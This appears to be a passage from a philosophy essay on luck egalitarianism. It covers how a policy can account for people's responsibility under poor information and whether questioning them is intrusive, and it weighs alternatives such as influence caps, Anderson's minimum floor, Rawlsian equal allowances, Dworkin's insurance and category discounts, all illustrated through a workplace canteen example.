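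Knight and Knight think such cases matter less than how well a policy does on average. They simulated a society in which equal numbers of people hold 5, 10 and 15 units, and equal numbers are responsible for 50%, 100% and 150% of what they hold. Someone at 150% deserves more than they have. The government's estimates of holdings and responsibility can each be wrong by up to 50 percentage points.

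Policies that took responsibility into account missed the luck egalitarian ideal by 36% on average. Policies that aimed at equal outcomes missed their own ideal by 27%, but the luck egalitarian one by 83%. Knight and Knight conclude that luck egalitarians should try to apply their view directly, even with poor information.

By Knight and Knight's formula, two-fifths of the 83% divergence comes from a ninth of the population, the people who hold 5 units and are responsible for half of them. Their ideal share is 2.5, but a policy of equal outcomes gives them about 10, a divergence of 300%. This error gives too much to people who started at the bottom, which Arneson would consider the more acceptable mistake.

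The result also depends on how often people deserve something other than equal treatment. In the simulation, responsibility varies widely. If only one person in ten chose their dissatisfaction, treating all complaints alike is right nine times out of ten. Knight and Knight also assume the government can estimate responsibility as accurately as holdings, and they leave aside people's reasons to misreport. They find that equality of outcome becomes easier to apply accurately than luck egalitarianism when information about responsibility is worse than information about holdings. The canteen has a similar problem, because it can check how much Joel enjoys the soup far more easily than it can find out why.

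### Whether asking does harm of its own

Even a perfectly accurate filter might wrong people by questioning them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made this objection to luck egalitarianism in 1999, and the philosopher Norman Daniels called tests of responsibility "intrusive and demeaning".

Jonathan Wolff calls the harm "shameful revelation". Firth (2013) explains in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?* that Wolff imagines someone who can't find work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for help, this person has to convince officials, and admit to himself, that he lacks the ability to do what others do easily. Wolff agrees with luck egalitarians about what is fair, but thinks respect matters too, so he sees a reason to prefer unconditional benefits.

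This harm affects honest people whose claims succeed. In the canteen, Ines would have to describe her symptoms, while Joel would only have to admit that he took some expensive courses, which he may enjoy talking about.

Firth replies that people feel ashamed when they think they lack something their worth depends on. In a society that fully accepted egalitarian principles, she argues, nobody would think a person's worth depends on marketable talents, so nobody would be ashamed to lack them. She offers this only as a defence of luck egalitarianism in an ideal society. The reply also doesn't cover everything people want to keep private. Ines may not want to discuss her digestion with her employer even if she is certain nobody would think less of her.

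Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, compares the questions to those of an insurer that asks its customers not to lie. Knight sees no reason for others to look down on honest claimants, because their bad luck could have happened to anyone. If people would look down on them anyway, he suggests withholding the help when the stigma would do more harm than the help would do good, though this leaves their disadvantage in place.

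Roemer has two replies to Anderson and Daniels. First, officials can treat everyone with the same present need alike, as his imaginary health ministry does, and accept that this may leave groups less equal than a more intrusive policy would. Second, researchers can collect private information from a small random sample, work out the best policy with and without it, and decide whether the information is worth having.

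A sample would suit the canteen's company quite well. If it interviewed 400 randomly chosen dissatisfied diners and 10% had chosen their dissatisfaction, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. The diners would have less reason to lie than under a filter, because their answers would not affect the weight of their own complaints. They could still misremember, and they would still lose some privacy. The company would learn roughly how common chosen dissatisfaction is, and so whether a filter could be worthwhile, but not whether Joel chose his.

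### Rules that don't depend on anyone's history

The canteen could limit how much influence any one diner has. With p = −1, someone at 0.2 has 16 times the influence of someone at 0.8, and the canteen could cap that ratio at 4 to 1. Lena and Karim would then lose three quarters of their advantage over the happier person without anybody judging them, but so would Ines. A median rule also limits influence, but it would ignore how strongly Ines feels. Any such limit gives up some of the extra protection for the worst-off, which was the reason for using an egalitarian objective.

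Another option is to guarantee everyone a minimum level of resources. Anderson proposes that people should always have access to what they need to function as human beings, workers and citizens, however they have behaved. The canteen might serve one nourishing dish every day that is safe for people with digestive disorders, and let anyone take it. Ines would not have to prove anything, and Karim could not improve the dish by giving it a bad rating. Guaranteeing a minimum satisfaction score, by contrast, would reward him for lying.

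Knight objects that Anderson's floor is low and that her theory barely addresses inequalities above it. Ines might eat boiled rice and chicken every day while her colleagues choose from 12 dishes. She would be safe and well fed, but her score might never rise above 0.3. A rule that guaranteed only the floor would give the canteen no reason to do more.

Rawls compared people by their primary goods instead of measuring their satisfaction. Primary goods are general-purpose resources, such as income, that any rational person would want more of. According to Arneson's *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, one of Rawls's reasons for not rewarding desert directly was that we can never reliably separate what people are responsible for from what they aren't. Rawls also expected people to adjust their aims to a fair share of resources.

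The canteen could follow him by giving every diner an allowance of £6 a day. Joel could spend £4 a day from Monday to Thursday and £14 on Friday. Neither he nor Lena would get anything extra for training, so Lena would have no reason to train to gain influence. But an equal allowance doesn't adjust for what people can do with their money. If every dish that Ines can digest costs £9, she could afford lunch on only three days a week.

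Arneson thinks this is unfair to people who end up badly off through no fault of their own. He also points out that people's choices affect what resources they have. Suppose a diner swaps half her allowance for extra holiday. If the company looked only at allowances, she would seem as deprived as someone whose allowance was halved by a payroll error. Rawls later proposed counting leisure as a primary good, which would deal with this case but not with every choice that leaves someone with less money.

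Dworkin would add insurance to the equal shares. He asks how much cover people would buy against a handicap if they all had the same resources and faced the same risk. The government then collects the premiums as taxes and pays compensation to people with the handicap. If 2% of diners have Ines's disorder and each needs an extra £3 a day, the premium is 6p a day per diner. Most people would probably buy that cover. Anderson worries that nobody would insure against very rare disabilities, but Knight replies that the rarer a condition is, the less the cover costs. At 1 in 10,000, the premium for the same benefit would be 0.03p a day.

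Joel would get nothing, because few people would pay to insure themselves against acquiring a taste they would be glad to have. The canteen would not have to ask him about his courses, but it would have to guess what insurance people would have bought in a situation that never arises, and Ines would still need a diagnosis. The diner who grew up in his parents' restaurant would also get nothing, although he never chose his taste, and Cohen, unlike Dworkin, would object to that.

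Finally, the canteen could discount kinds of claim instead of judging the people who make them. It could, for instance, give all requests for luxury ingredients half the usual weight. If 60% of these requests come from people who trained their palates, the rule would also penalise the people who made the other 40%. Goodin doubts that treating whole categories according to their average deservingness is any more just than judging individuals. People could also avoid the discount by rewording their requests. Joel could say he wants the same consommé because it is gentle on the stomach.

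Discounting requests by the cost of the dish would be harder to evade. If a dish cost three times as much as the others, requests for it could count a third as much, whatever reason people gave. But this would also reduce the weight of Ines's requests if her food was expensive. To avoid that, the canteen would have to exempt medical diets and then decide who has a medical condition.
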